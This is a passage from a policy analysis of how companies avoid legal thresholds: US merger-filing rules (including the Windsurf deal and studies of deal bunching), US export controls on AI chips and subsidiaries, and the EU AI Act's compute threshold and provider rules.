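Aggregation also cannot capture what the law does not count. Suppose Google had followed its licence-and-hire deal by buying the remainder company for $100 million. It would have spent $2.5 billion on the whole of Windsurf, but the HSR total would have been $100 million because the licence and the hiring would have added nothing to it, and Google would not have had to file. An authority would at least have had a good argument under Rule 801.90, because Google would have ended up owning the entire business. That argument is much weaker with Cognition as the second buyer, since Google did not get the product or the customers in form or in substance.

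A legislature could instead require authorities to add up the value of everything that leaves a company within a set period, whoever takes it. At Windsurf, the total would have been about $2.65 billion in four days. But Cognition might then have had to wait for clearance because of a deal it had no part in, while 200 employees waited to learn whether they would keep their jobs.

### Why Windsurf was divided

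No public evidence shows that anyone divided Windsurf to stay below a threshold, and the division may well have had commercial causes. Windsurf had first tried to sell the whole company. Google wanted engineers for Gemini and had little obvious need for another company's coding product. Cognition gained customers and a sales team. Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured* reports that the FTC considers reasons other than avoidance when it judges a deal's structure.

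Speed probably also appealed to Windsurf, whose sale had just collapsed, though after the Canon case it is a more awkward reason for Google to give. Speed might explain why Google chose a licence, but not why Cognition bought the rest.

American officials have been more suspicious. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, suggested as early as 2021 that technology companies might be structuring deals to avoid filing (WilmerHale, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, 2026). In March 2026 the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acqui-hires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). What happened at Windsurf is hard to reconcile with the claim that this is their only purpose.

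The senators who wrote to the agencies in February 2026 also overstated the case. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, says that Google took Windsurf's two founders and "the research and development team". The Reuters story it cites, by Cai and colleagues, says only that some members of that team moved. The senators call the deal a de facto merger, a description that fits better if the whole team went.

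The harm to competition also looks smaller than in Nvidia's deal with Groq. Windsurf's annualised revenue was about a sixth of the roughly $500 million earned by Cursor, another AI coding tool, and Cognition kept Windsurf's product on the market. But Google hired the people most likely to have built Windsurf's next product, and no authority is known to have examined how that affected competition.

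## How firms responded when the US raised its filing threshold in 2001

Ordinary mergers provide better evidence of how firms generally respond to a legal threshold, because there are too few large AI deals to measure this. On 2 February 2001 the US raised the minimum deal value for filing under the HSR Act from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted about 1,700 deals a year that companies would previously have reported.

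Firms can respond to an exemption by making more of the newly exempt deals. For example, a company might buy a $30 million competitor because no agency will review the purchase. Firms can also resize a deal that would otherwise need review so that it falls below the threshold. A company that would have paid $55 million for a business might instead pay $49 million and give the founder a well-paid job. Only resizing is structuring, because it changes the form of a deal rather than which deals a firm makes. Showing that firms resized deals takes different evidence from showing that they made more exempt ones.

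### More mergers between competitors

The 2001 amendment changed which deals companies had to report, but not which deals were lawful. It also raised filing fees for larger deals and, from 2005, tied the threshold to economic growth. The old $15 million threshold had never been adjusted, so inflation had brought ever smaller deals under the Act.

In *Stealth Consolidation*, the economist Thomas Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing two groups of American mergers between 1994 and 2011. Newly exempt mergers were big enough to need reporting before the amendment but not after it, while never-exempt mergers were big enough throughout. Wollmann's online appendix (2018) gives the yearly averages, excluding 2001.

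| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, newly exempt | 1,732 | 5 |
| Notifications, never exempt | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations, newly exempt | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations, never exempt | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers, newly exempt | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Mergers, never exempt | 1,536 | 1,271 |

The agencies investigated about 7.5% of the smaller mergers before the change and about 0.8% after it. The rate for the larger mergers stayed between 18% and 20%. The agencies could still investigate any of the exempt deals, but they no longer heard about most of them.

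Mergers of both sizes became less common after 2001, when the dot-com boom had ended, so a simple count would suggest that the exemption discouraged small deals. Wollmann therefore looked at mergers between competitors, meaning companies in the same industry, which have the most to fear from a review. The calculation subtracts one difference from another:

extra competitor mergers = (change in competitor mergers − change in other mergers, among newly exempt deals) − (the same difference among never-exempt deals)

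When the analysis is limited to deals of up to $150 million, competitor mergers rose by 293 a year relative to other mergers in the newly exempt group, and by 58 in the never-exempt group. The exemption therefore accounts for about 235 additional mergers between competitors each year, roughly a fifth more than there would otherwise have been. The estimate is 324 a year when deals of every size are included, and 241 without the software industry, which made up about a tenth of the exempt competitor mergers. The targets had average sales of about $15 million, so 324 mergers a year over ten years would involve targets with combined sales of about $50 billion.

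Wollmann attributes the rise to lost deterrence, since many competitors never propose a merger that they expect an agency to examine and perhaps block. It is less likely that firms were mostly repricing larger deals to fall below $50 million, because mergers between competitors above that line did not become rarer relative to other mergers.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that a rise in mergers between competitors does not show that customers were worse off. That was fair at the time, because Wollmann had counted deals but had not measured prices or quality. Wollmann's later study of American kidney dialysis clinics partly answers the objection. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt mergers in that industry almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and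 made care worse. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought roughly $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. However, dialysis patients have to use a clinic near home, so a small merger can create a local monopoly more easily than in most industries.

The 2019 study also left out about 60% of mergers because the companies had not published a price. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann examined 73,685 of these deals and found the same pattern. Mergers between competitors and other mergers rose and fell together until 2001, then diverged sharply. Deals with unpublished prices also became nearly 50% more common relative to deals with published ones. Antitrust lawyers had been warning clients that an announcement could alert the authorities to an exempt deal, so Wollmann thinks some companies withheld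 prices deliberately.

*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) compares industries that were more and less exposed to the 2001 change. It associates the change with a shift towards same-industry deals and repeat buyers, with marked differences between goods and services. It also finds a shift towards larger deals, which Wollmann's explanation doesn't obviously predict. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports similar evidence from many of the other countries that relaxed their notification rules.

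### Bunching and how to detect it

Researchers look for resizing in the distribution of deal values around the threshold. If firms have no legal reason to prefer one side, the number of deals should change smoothly with price. Suppose the threshold is $100 million and, based on neighbouring price bands, researchers expect about 50 deals between $95 million and $100 million. If there are 70, the extra 20 are called bunching. A common statistical test estimates the distribution separately on each side of the threshold and checks whether the two estimates meet there.

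Wollmann did not use this method for the 2001 change because the new threshold was a round number. The data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only nine between $50.05 million and $50.15 million. People like to agree on round prices, so the spike at $50 million is little evidence of the HSR Act's effect. Once the threshold began to change each year, it fell on less round numbers, and researchers could separate the Act's effect from the preference for round prices.

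Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. According to their earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), which used data from 2001 to 2019, this cluster moved each year with the threshold. It did not appear at the following year's threshold, which had no legal effect yet, or among hotel and real-estate deals, which are exempt from filing whatever their price. Round numbers and the general popularity of deals of that size are therefore unlikely to explain the cluster.

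The terms of the deals suggest how the parties kept the price below the threshold. Contracts just below the line more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs. An earnout's value on the day of the deal is partly a matter of judgment. If a buyer pays $90 million in cash and promises up to $20 million more, valuing the promise at $10 million instead of $15 million lowers the total from $105 million to $100 million. That would have put the deal below the 2022 threshold of $101 million.

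Buyers in these deals also paid lower premiums for private companies, but they offered other benefits in return. They were more likely to pay entirely in cash, to employ the target's chief executive afterwards and to extend the insurance that covers its directors. They also agreed to bear more losses themselves before claiming damages from the seller. Some of this is ordinary bargaining. But if a generous salary is part of the purchase price, leaving it out of the deal's value looks more like evasion than avoidance. One could similarly ask whether Google's pay for the people it hired from Windsurf was part of the price of that deal.

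Bunching is evidence about a group of deals and can't identify which ones were resized. If there are 140 deals where 100 would be expected, only 40 are surplus. Most companies just below the threshold may therefore have done nothing unusual, and an agency would still need internal documents to bring a case over any one deal.

Later work largely supports the finding, at least for private companies. Two master's students at KU Leuven, Olivier Defoor and Timon Denayer, found the same spike in nearly 10,000 American deals from 2004 to 2023, according to Financial Forum. All-cash deals were more than twice as likely to fall just below the threshold. Private-equity buyers seemed especially likely to buy just below it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the students accounted for how often such buyers pay cash.

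Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, ran a similar test and found bunching below the threshold among deals for private targets but not among deals for listed companies. A listed company has a visible market price, and its shareholders usually vote on the sale, so the parties have little room to understate its value. The contrast suggests that parties resize deals when they have discretion over the measured value.

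Their study also helps separate the effects of resizing deals from the effects of having no review. Among 201 mergers within $10 million of the filing threshold, the companies that had not needed to file cut research spending, patenting and investment more than those that had. Nobody appears to have manipulated the prices of these deals, so the unreviewed mergers seem to have reduced innovation even when companies had not structured them to avoid filing.

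If the prospect of review deters many mergers, as Wollmann's account implies, there should be a shortage of deals just above the threshold. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found none, even among competitors, though their sample may be too small to reveal a modest shortage. Listed companies also have little in common with the dialysis clinics and pest-control firms in Wollmann's data, so deterrence may work differently for them.

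### Drug projects that ended after a purchase

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looks at why a buyer might want to avoid review. It follows more than 16,000 drug projects and classes a purchase as overlapping when the buyer already had a drug or project for the same kind of treatment, with the same mechanism. Development was 23.4% less likely to continue after an overlapping purchase than after a non-overlapping one. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of all the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer meant to shut the project down.

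They studied a higher threshold than Wollmann did. Drug start-ups usually have too few sales or assets to meet the HSR Act's test of company size, so the threshold that mattered for them was the deal value above which that test no longer applies. It was $200 million in 2000 values and is now $535.5 million. AI start-ups can use the same gap, because their value lies mostly in software and know-how that may not appear on a balance sheet. Research by Stewart, Kepler and Charles McClure, described in ProMarket, found that thousands of large deals, particularly in technology and pharmaceuticals, escape review because such intangible assets don't count toward the thresholds.

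Cunningham and colleagues found that acquisitions clustered within 5% below the filing threshold, but only when the target's drug project overlapped with the buyer's portfolio. They then compared what had happened to the projects by June 2017.

| Outcome | Up to 5% below the line | Up to 5% above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Still in development | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |

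Cheaper projects might simply be worse, so the economists repeated the comparison around a made-up threshold based on $150 million and found no significant difference in launches or discontinuations. This is a good check, but the underlying counts are small. A launch rate of 1.8% could be one drug out of 56, and one or two more launches would have narrowed the gap considerably.

Buyers who expected trouble from a review may have resized their deals, or buyers may have looked for overlapping projects that were already cheap enough to be exempt. Either could explain the bunching, and the data cannot fully separate the two. Critics have concentrated on the motive. *Killing Innovation*, an article in a Yale law journal, lists other reasons for ending an overlapping project, including safety problems that affect a whole class of drugs. *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, from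 the economics consultancy Economists Incorporated, disputes the definition of overlap. The economists being criticized had tested several innocent explanations. For example, projects from companies with only one drug showed the same decline, so buyers were not just choosing the best of several.

Another of those tests limits how far the study applies to AI. Only 22% of the inventors at the purchased drug companies went on to work for the buyer, which suggests the buyers did not want the companies for their staff. In the licence-and-hire deals, the staff were much of what Microsoft, Google and Nvidia paid for. Those buyers may still have removed a competitor, but not by buying a project and stopping its development.

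### What carries over to AI law

AI laws also use published thresholds, such as amounts of training compute, and companies near them have a lot of money at stake and can hire the same law firms that advise on mergers. The merger studies suggest looking for avoidance where a company has the most to lose from scrutiny and some choice about how to calculate the number. An earnout gives merging companies that choice. An AI developer may have it when deciding which stages of training count, though, as Heim and Koessler argue, it cannot easily cut the compute it actually uses without weakening the model.

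Wollmann's newly exempt group alone had about 2,000 mergers a year, while only a few developers train models near the highest compute thresholds. With so few developers, no statistical test could distinguish bunching from coincidence, so a regulator would have to rely on technical records and internal documents. But it could examine every developer individually, which the merger agencies could never do with every small deal.

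Public attention should also help. Small mergers escaped investigation largely because the agencies did not know about them, whereas a major AI developer can hardly release a new model unnoticed. But the public may not know how much compute went into the model, so attention provides only part of the information that a mandatory report would contain.

Lawmakers should also expect companies to do more of what a threshold exempts, just as competitors made more mergers below the US filing threshold after it was raised in 2001. An anti-avoidance rule would not stop this, because a developer that trains many models well below a threshold has not disguised anything. If those models turn out to be dangerous, the remedy is to change the threshold.

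## Export controls, new subsidiaries and redesigned chips

The US government has changed its export controls on AI chips several times since October 2022, often because companies had found lawful ways around them. Export controls require a seller to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American rules. A sale can need a licence because of who the buyer is, how powerful the product is or where it is going, and companies have adapted to all three tests.

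### The Entity List

BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and other organisations that it believes act, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to supply them with American technology that other buyers could often get without one, and BIS usually refuses. Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and its branches, but not legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary to buy what the parent could not. BIS could list the subsidiary too, but by then the parent might have set up another.

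In October 2023 BIS listed Biren, a Shanghai company that designs AI chips, along with more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Kharon, which sells ownership data to exporters, later found two more subsidiaries in corporate records. The listing did not cover them because Biren had formed them afterward. One of them, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology, describes its business as chip design and the import and export of technology. The AI developer Zhipu set up a wholly owned subsidiary, with about $63 million in capital, about five weeks after its own listing.

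Kharon presents these cases as risks and reports no purchases by the new companies. It also had a commercial interest, since a rule about ownership would bring it customers. Companies form subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, such as opening an office in another city. The new subsidiaries still needed a licence to buy the most powerful AI chips, as any buyer in China does. They avoided only the extra restrictions on other American technology, and passing such goods to a listed parent without a licence would have been evasion.

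### The 50 percent rule

BIS changed the test on 29 September 2025. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The US Treasury already used a similar test for financial sanctions. BIS adds up the stakes of all the listed owners, even if they have nothing to do with each other, as in its own example:

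- Company A is on the list and owns 35% of Company C.
- Company B is on the list and owns 15% of Company C. The total is 50%, so the restrictions apply to C.
- Company C owns 50% of Company D, so the restrictions apply to D as well.

As under the HSR rules, the percentages are not multiplied down the chain, so D counts even though A and B together hold only a 25% economic interest in it. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to C and D.

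Suppose B sells one percentage point of C to an unlisted investor. Listed companies now own 49% of C, so both C and D fall outside the rule. Because the rule measures ownership, not control, this is true even if a listed owner still chooses C's managers. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025), BIS chose ownership because control is harder to measure. To cover part of the gap, BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign and investigate further. It can also list a company like C by name.

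The rule required exporters to trace a customer's owners, and the owners' owners, when previously they could check the customer's name against a free government list. Exporters are liable even for an honest mistake about who owns a customer, and they generally needed a licence if they could not work out the ownership percentages. Gibson Dunn points out that Chinese company registers are often incomplete and that Russia lets some companies hide their owners. Large exporters already check ownership because of financial sanctions, but many small ones would have to start paying for the data. The firm also expects some exporters and banks to turn away lawful business to be safe.

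BIS estimated that extending the Entity List in this way would add about 170 licence applications a year. Gibson Dunn thinks the rule restricted thousands more companies, potentially tens of thousands. Both could be right if most sellers dropped the affected customers instead of applying for licences, but then the number of applications would be a poor measure of the cost.

The older system had drawbacks too, because BIS had to find each new subsidiary and publish a rule naming it, and the parent always knew about the subsidiary before BIS did. A seller can at least ask a customer for documents before shipping.

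The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Busan, South Korea. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as part of an exchange. The law firm Blank Rome reports that China in turn suspended the restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets that it had announced in October.

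The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) gives no reason for the extension, while DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the US-China trade truce. For now, the restrictions again don't cover a listed company's new subsidiary unless BIS names it, though Kharon notes that BIS still enforces the law against front companies. The ownership test was in force for only six weeks, too short a time to tell how well it worked, before BIS gave it up in a trade negotiation.

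### Slower links and performance density

In its first limits on AI chips, BIS (2022) used two measures, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it exceeded both. One was the speed of its links to other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide. The other was a processing score with a limit of 4,800:

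processing score = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing score but links that run at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower links.

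Link speed matters because developers train a large model on many chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can make up for some of the lost speed with careful programming. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open models when it appeared in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS (2023) replaced the limits in October of that year. It dropped link speed from the definition, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, so slowing the links no longer helped. Relying on the processing score alone would have left another way out, because a Chinese company could buy a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* describes as a response to that workaround:

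performance density = processing score ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and therefore a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would score 2,496, well below 4,800, and two halves would do roughly the work of one A100. But each half would still have a density of 6.0. Combining the thresholds that Export Compliance Daily reports, the new rule covered a data-centre chip if it met any of these conditions:

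- a processing score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met none of the criteria for control. Nvidia did this by switching off much of a large chip's processing power. A lower density requires more silicon for the same performance, so the new measure made avoidance more expensive but did not prevent it.

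The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, and the 2023 limits did not count memory speed. Memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much more useful for answering users' requests than you would expect from its processing score. The figures in the table come from Nvidia's published specifications, with the scores calculated as above.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
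|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Outside | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Outside | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Outside | Outside |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Covered | Covered |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Three months later Nvidia said that US officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In August it reportedly agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging their own companies from buying the chip.

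BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence review for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review, although its score is more than six times the H20's. AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, also qualifies. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit chips that already existed.

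A chip qualifies for the easier licensing policy only if it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Shipments to China cannot exceed half the number that American customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. A chip designed only for China cannot meet these conditions, so the policy gives Nvidia no reason to make another China-only chip like the H20.

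### Redesign and smuggling

Nvidia sold the A800 and the H20 openly, and the chips had the limits it advertised, so this was avoidance, whereas smuggling is evasion. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Better thresholds would not have stopped them, because the chips already far exceeded the existing ones. BIS would have needed inspections and a way to trace chips after their sale.

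The argument for redesign is that a company that builds a chip below a published limit is doing what the rule allows. The sales also fund research, and Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's. The argument against it is that BIS introduced the limits to stop China from training advanced AI with American chips, and the H800 was good enough for such training. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI work, she would put it under export controls the next day.

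The defence is a good answer to the charge that Nvidia broke the rules, but it does not help BIS decide where to set the limits. A warning like Raimondo's makes a published limit less reliable for companies planning products years ahead.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Beijing could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that BIS would not have let it buy.

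Overseas subsidiaries can similarly give restricted companies access to finished AI models. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The paper argues that a restricted parent company can legally get access this way, and that controls that target named companies and countries will always lag behind corporate structures.

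The example is weaker than it sounds. The three parent companies are on a Pentagon list that restricts military purchasing, which is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself ban exports to them. Google and OpenAI also said they allow such customers under conditions, which for Google include a ban on using its models' outputs to train rival models. The example still shows that a customer's address reveals little about who owns it.

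BIS addressed rented chips in a new rule on 19 November 2026, which it said was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule applies to the shipment of the chips, and renting them still does not count as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

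Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as a combined processing score of 12,000,000. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which at full rated speed would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for training compute.

The rule also covers the two most obvious ways around that threshold. It classifies customers by where their ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese even if neither is on any list. An aggregation rule adds together data centres that share work and data as one system. A data centre that buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the new use.

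BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it fears buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is more serious for operators that want to buy more American chips than for those that have all they need. Morrison Foerster also says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. Operators had reason to rely on advice that BIS gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014, so punishing them for following it would be hard to justify.

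There is a reasonable case for not restricting chip rentals, because the operator can monitor how a customer uses the chips and cut off access, whereas a seller has little power over a chip after delivery. But that safeguard works only if the operator is willing to lose a large customer. Without the new rule, a Chinese developer with enough money could have rented as much computing power as it wanted, which would have made the limits on importing chips much less effective.

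### How long each repair took

| Way around the controls | Repair | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, from November 2022 | New chip limits, October 2023 | 11 months | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| H20, on sale from 2024 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | About a year | Officials promised licences in July 2025, and BIS eased its policy on stronger chips in January 2026 |
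| New subsidiaries, such as Biren's after October 2023 | Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Almost two years after Biren's listing, 28 after the Entity List began | BIS suspended the rule after six weeks |
| Chips rented abroad, after the October 2022 limits | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Four years | Lawyers began advising data centres on how to separate their Chinese customers |

Raimondo had spoken of acting the "next day", but action on the H20 took sixteen months. BIS can still act more quickly than most regulators, because US law exempts its export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. It can put a new limit into force on the day of publication, as it did in November 2026. A legislature would normally need much longer to change a number written into a statute.

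The remote-access rule is too new to know how companies will respond. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites check whether BIS would count those sites together and consider serving Chinese customers separately. That is ordinary legal advice, but an operator could also spread those customers over unconnected data centres and keep each one below 12,000,000. Training one large model across such sites would be difficult, but running a finished model would be much easier because each request needs only a few chips.

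The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. Chips that stay in the country are not exported, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent them.

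## Compute thresholds and providers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A firm could avoid those duties by keeping the compute it must count below the threshold, or by dividing the work so that nobody is the provider of the finished model.

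### The presumption and the Commission's powers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must supply the evidence and meet its duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a developer whose model barely passes 10^25 FLOP today has a better argument than it would have had in 2024.

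The Commission can also designate a model that stays below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as benchmark results and the number of business users. The HSR Act gives the American agencies no such power over a deal honestly priced just below its threshold. Designation still leaves the developer some time, because the Commission has to find out about the model without a notification and the extra duties begin only when it informs the provider of its decision.

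The Commission can also change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks to it, without a new law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold, the part of the test that developers can most easily plan around, one of its priorities for 2026, but gave less priority to the systemic-risk criteria.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the main training run, and those that expect to stay below the threshold should keep counting throughout the model's life.

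### Who the provider is

A model's provider is whoever develops it, or commissions another firm to develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, but another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there, that other firm becomes the provider.

The guidelines treat a model as beginning with its main pre-training run and count any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, even after release. Otherwise a developer could call each round of training a new model and restart the compute count.

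The Act's text offers less support for the Commission's position on this point. Recital 111, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the compute total, counts only work done "prior to deployment". A developer that released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then kept training it could cite those words to argue that the later training does not count. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

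Different rules apply when an independent firm modifies someone else's model. The Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses compute as a rough test. The modifier becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. When they do, they must document only the modification.

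A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate the original model's compute. The guidelines then substitute a fixed figure: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is classed as a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it is not. (10^23 FLOP is roughly where the Commission starts to treat a model that generates text or images as general-purpose.)

### One model and two firms

Suppose firm A trains the model from the earlier calculation, with 100 billion parameters and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Firm B then trains it further with another 2 × 10^24:

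9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The finished model's total compute is 10% above the threshold, regardless of who did the work. But B used only 22% as much compute as A, which is less than one third.

| Arrangement | Who is responsible for the finished model | Compute counted | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does both stages | A | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| B does the second stage for A, and A releases the model | A | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
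| A does the first stage for B, and B releases the model | B | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| B independently modifies a model that A has released | Nobody new; A is still the provider of the original | 9 × 10^24 for A | No |

A contract between the firms matters only if one acts on the other's behalf. If firm B paid firm A for a copy of the model under an ordinary licence and improved it for B's own product, the guidelines would seem to treat the two firms as unrelated. This would give lawyers a reason to write a licence where the firms might otherwise have agreed on a commission.

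The Commission could disregard that label. It decides case by case who modified a model, and says control over the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor. If B trained the model through A's servers and never held the weights, the Commission could attribute the modification to A.

Unlike the HSR rules, the test for modifiers doesn't mention common ownership. If A and B were subsidiaries of the same group, the Commission would probably argue that one had acted for the other, but it would have to show this from the facts.

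The gap is narrow, at least for a single modification. If A's model took less than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, B would have to add more than a third to reach 10^25, which would make B a provider. If A's model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, B could push the total over the threshold without becoming a provider, but only up to about 1.33 × 10^25. A chain of eight independent firms, each adding a third to the compute of the model it received, could increase the total tenfold, but they would probably not do this unless at least one of them was acting for another.

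B is better off if A publishes its compute figures. If B could not estimate A's compute, the threshold for B's work would be a third of 10^23 FLOP. B's work exceeds that 60 times over, so B would become a provider. B would presumably also have to work out whether the finished model exceeded 10^25 FLOP without knowing how much compute A used.

### Getting more from less training compute

A developer working alone can also stay below a threshold by getting more capability from the same amount of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four ways to do this and suggested how regulators could correct for each.

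| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A reliable general improvement once it adds about 15% to the original compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or use a threshold 10 times lower |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24, or cautiously to 2 × 10^24 |
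| More inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times the training compute | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specially prepared dataset. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much fine-tuning compute makes a meaningful difference, using a published formula that relates compute to a model's prediction error. Because error varies by about 1% from run to run, they calculated the compute needed to reduce it by 2%, which is 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute. They rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15%.

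They made this proposal for a US executive order that did not specify whether fine-tuning counted and that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU recital already includes fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a fully cumulative count would also cover the small amounts of compute that developers use to make models follow human preferences. Their 15% rule would still count firm B's 22%. Unlike the Commission's one-third criterion, which determines who is responsible, their rule determines which compute counts.

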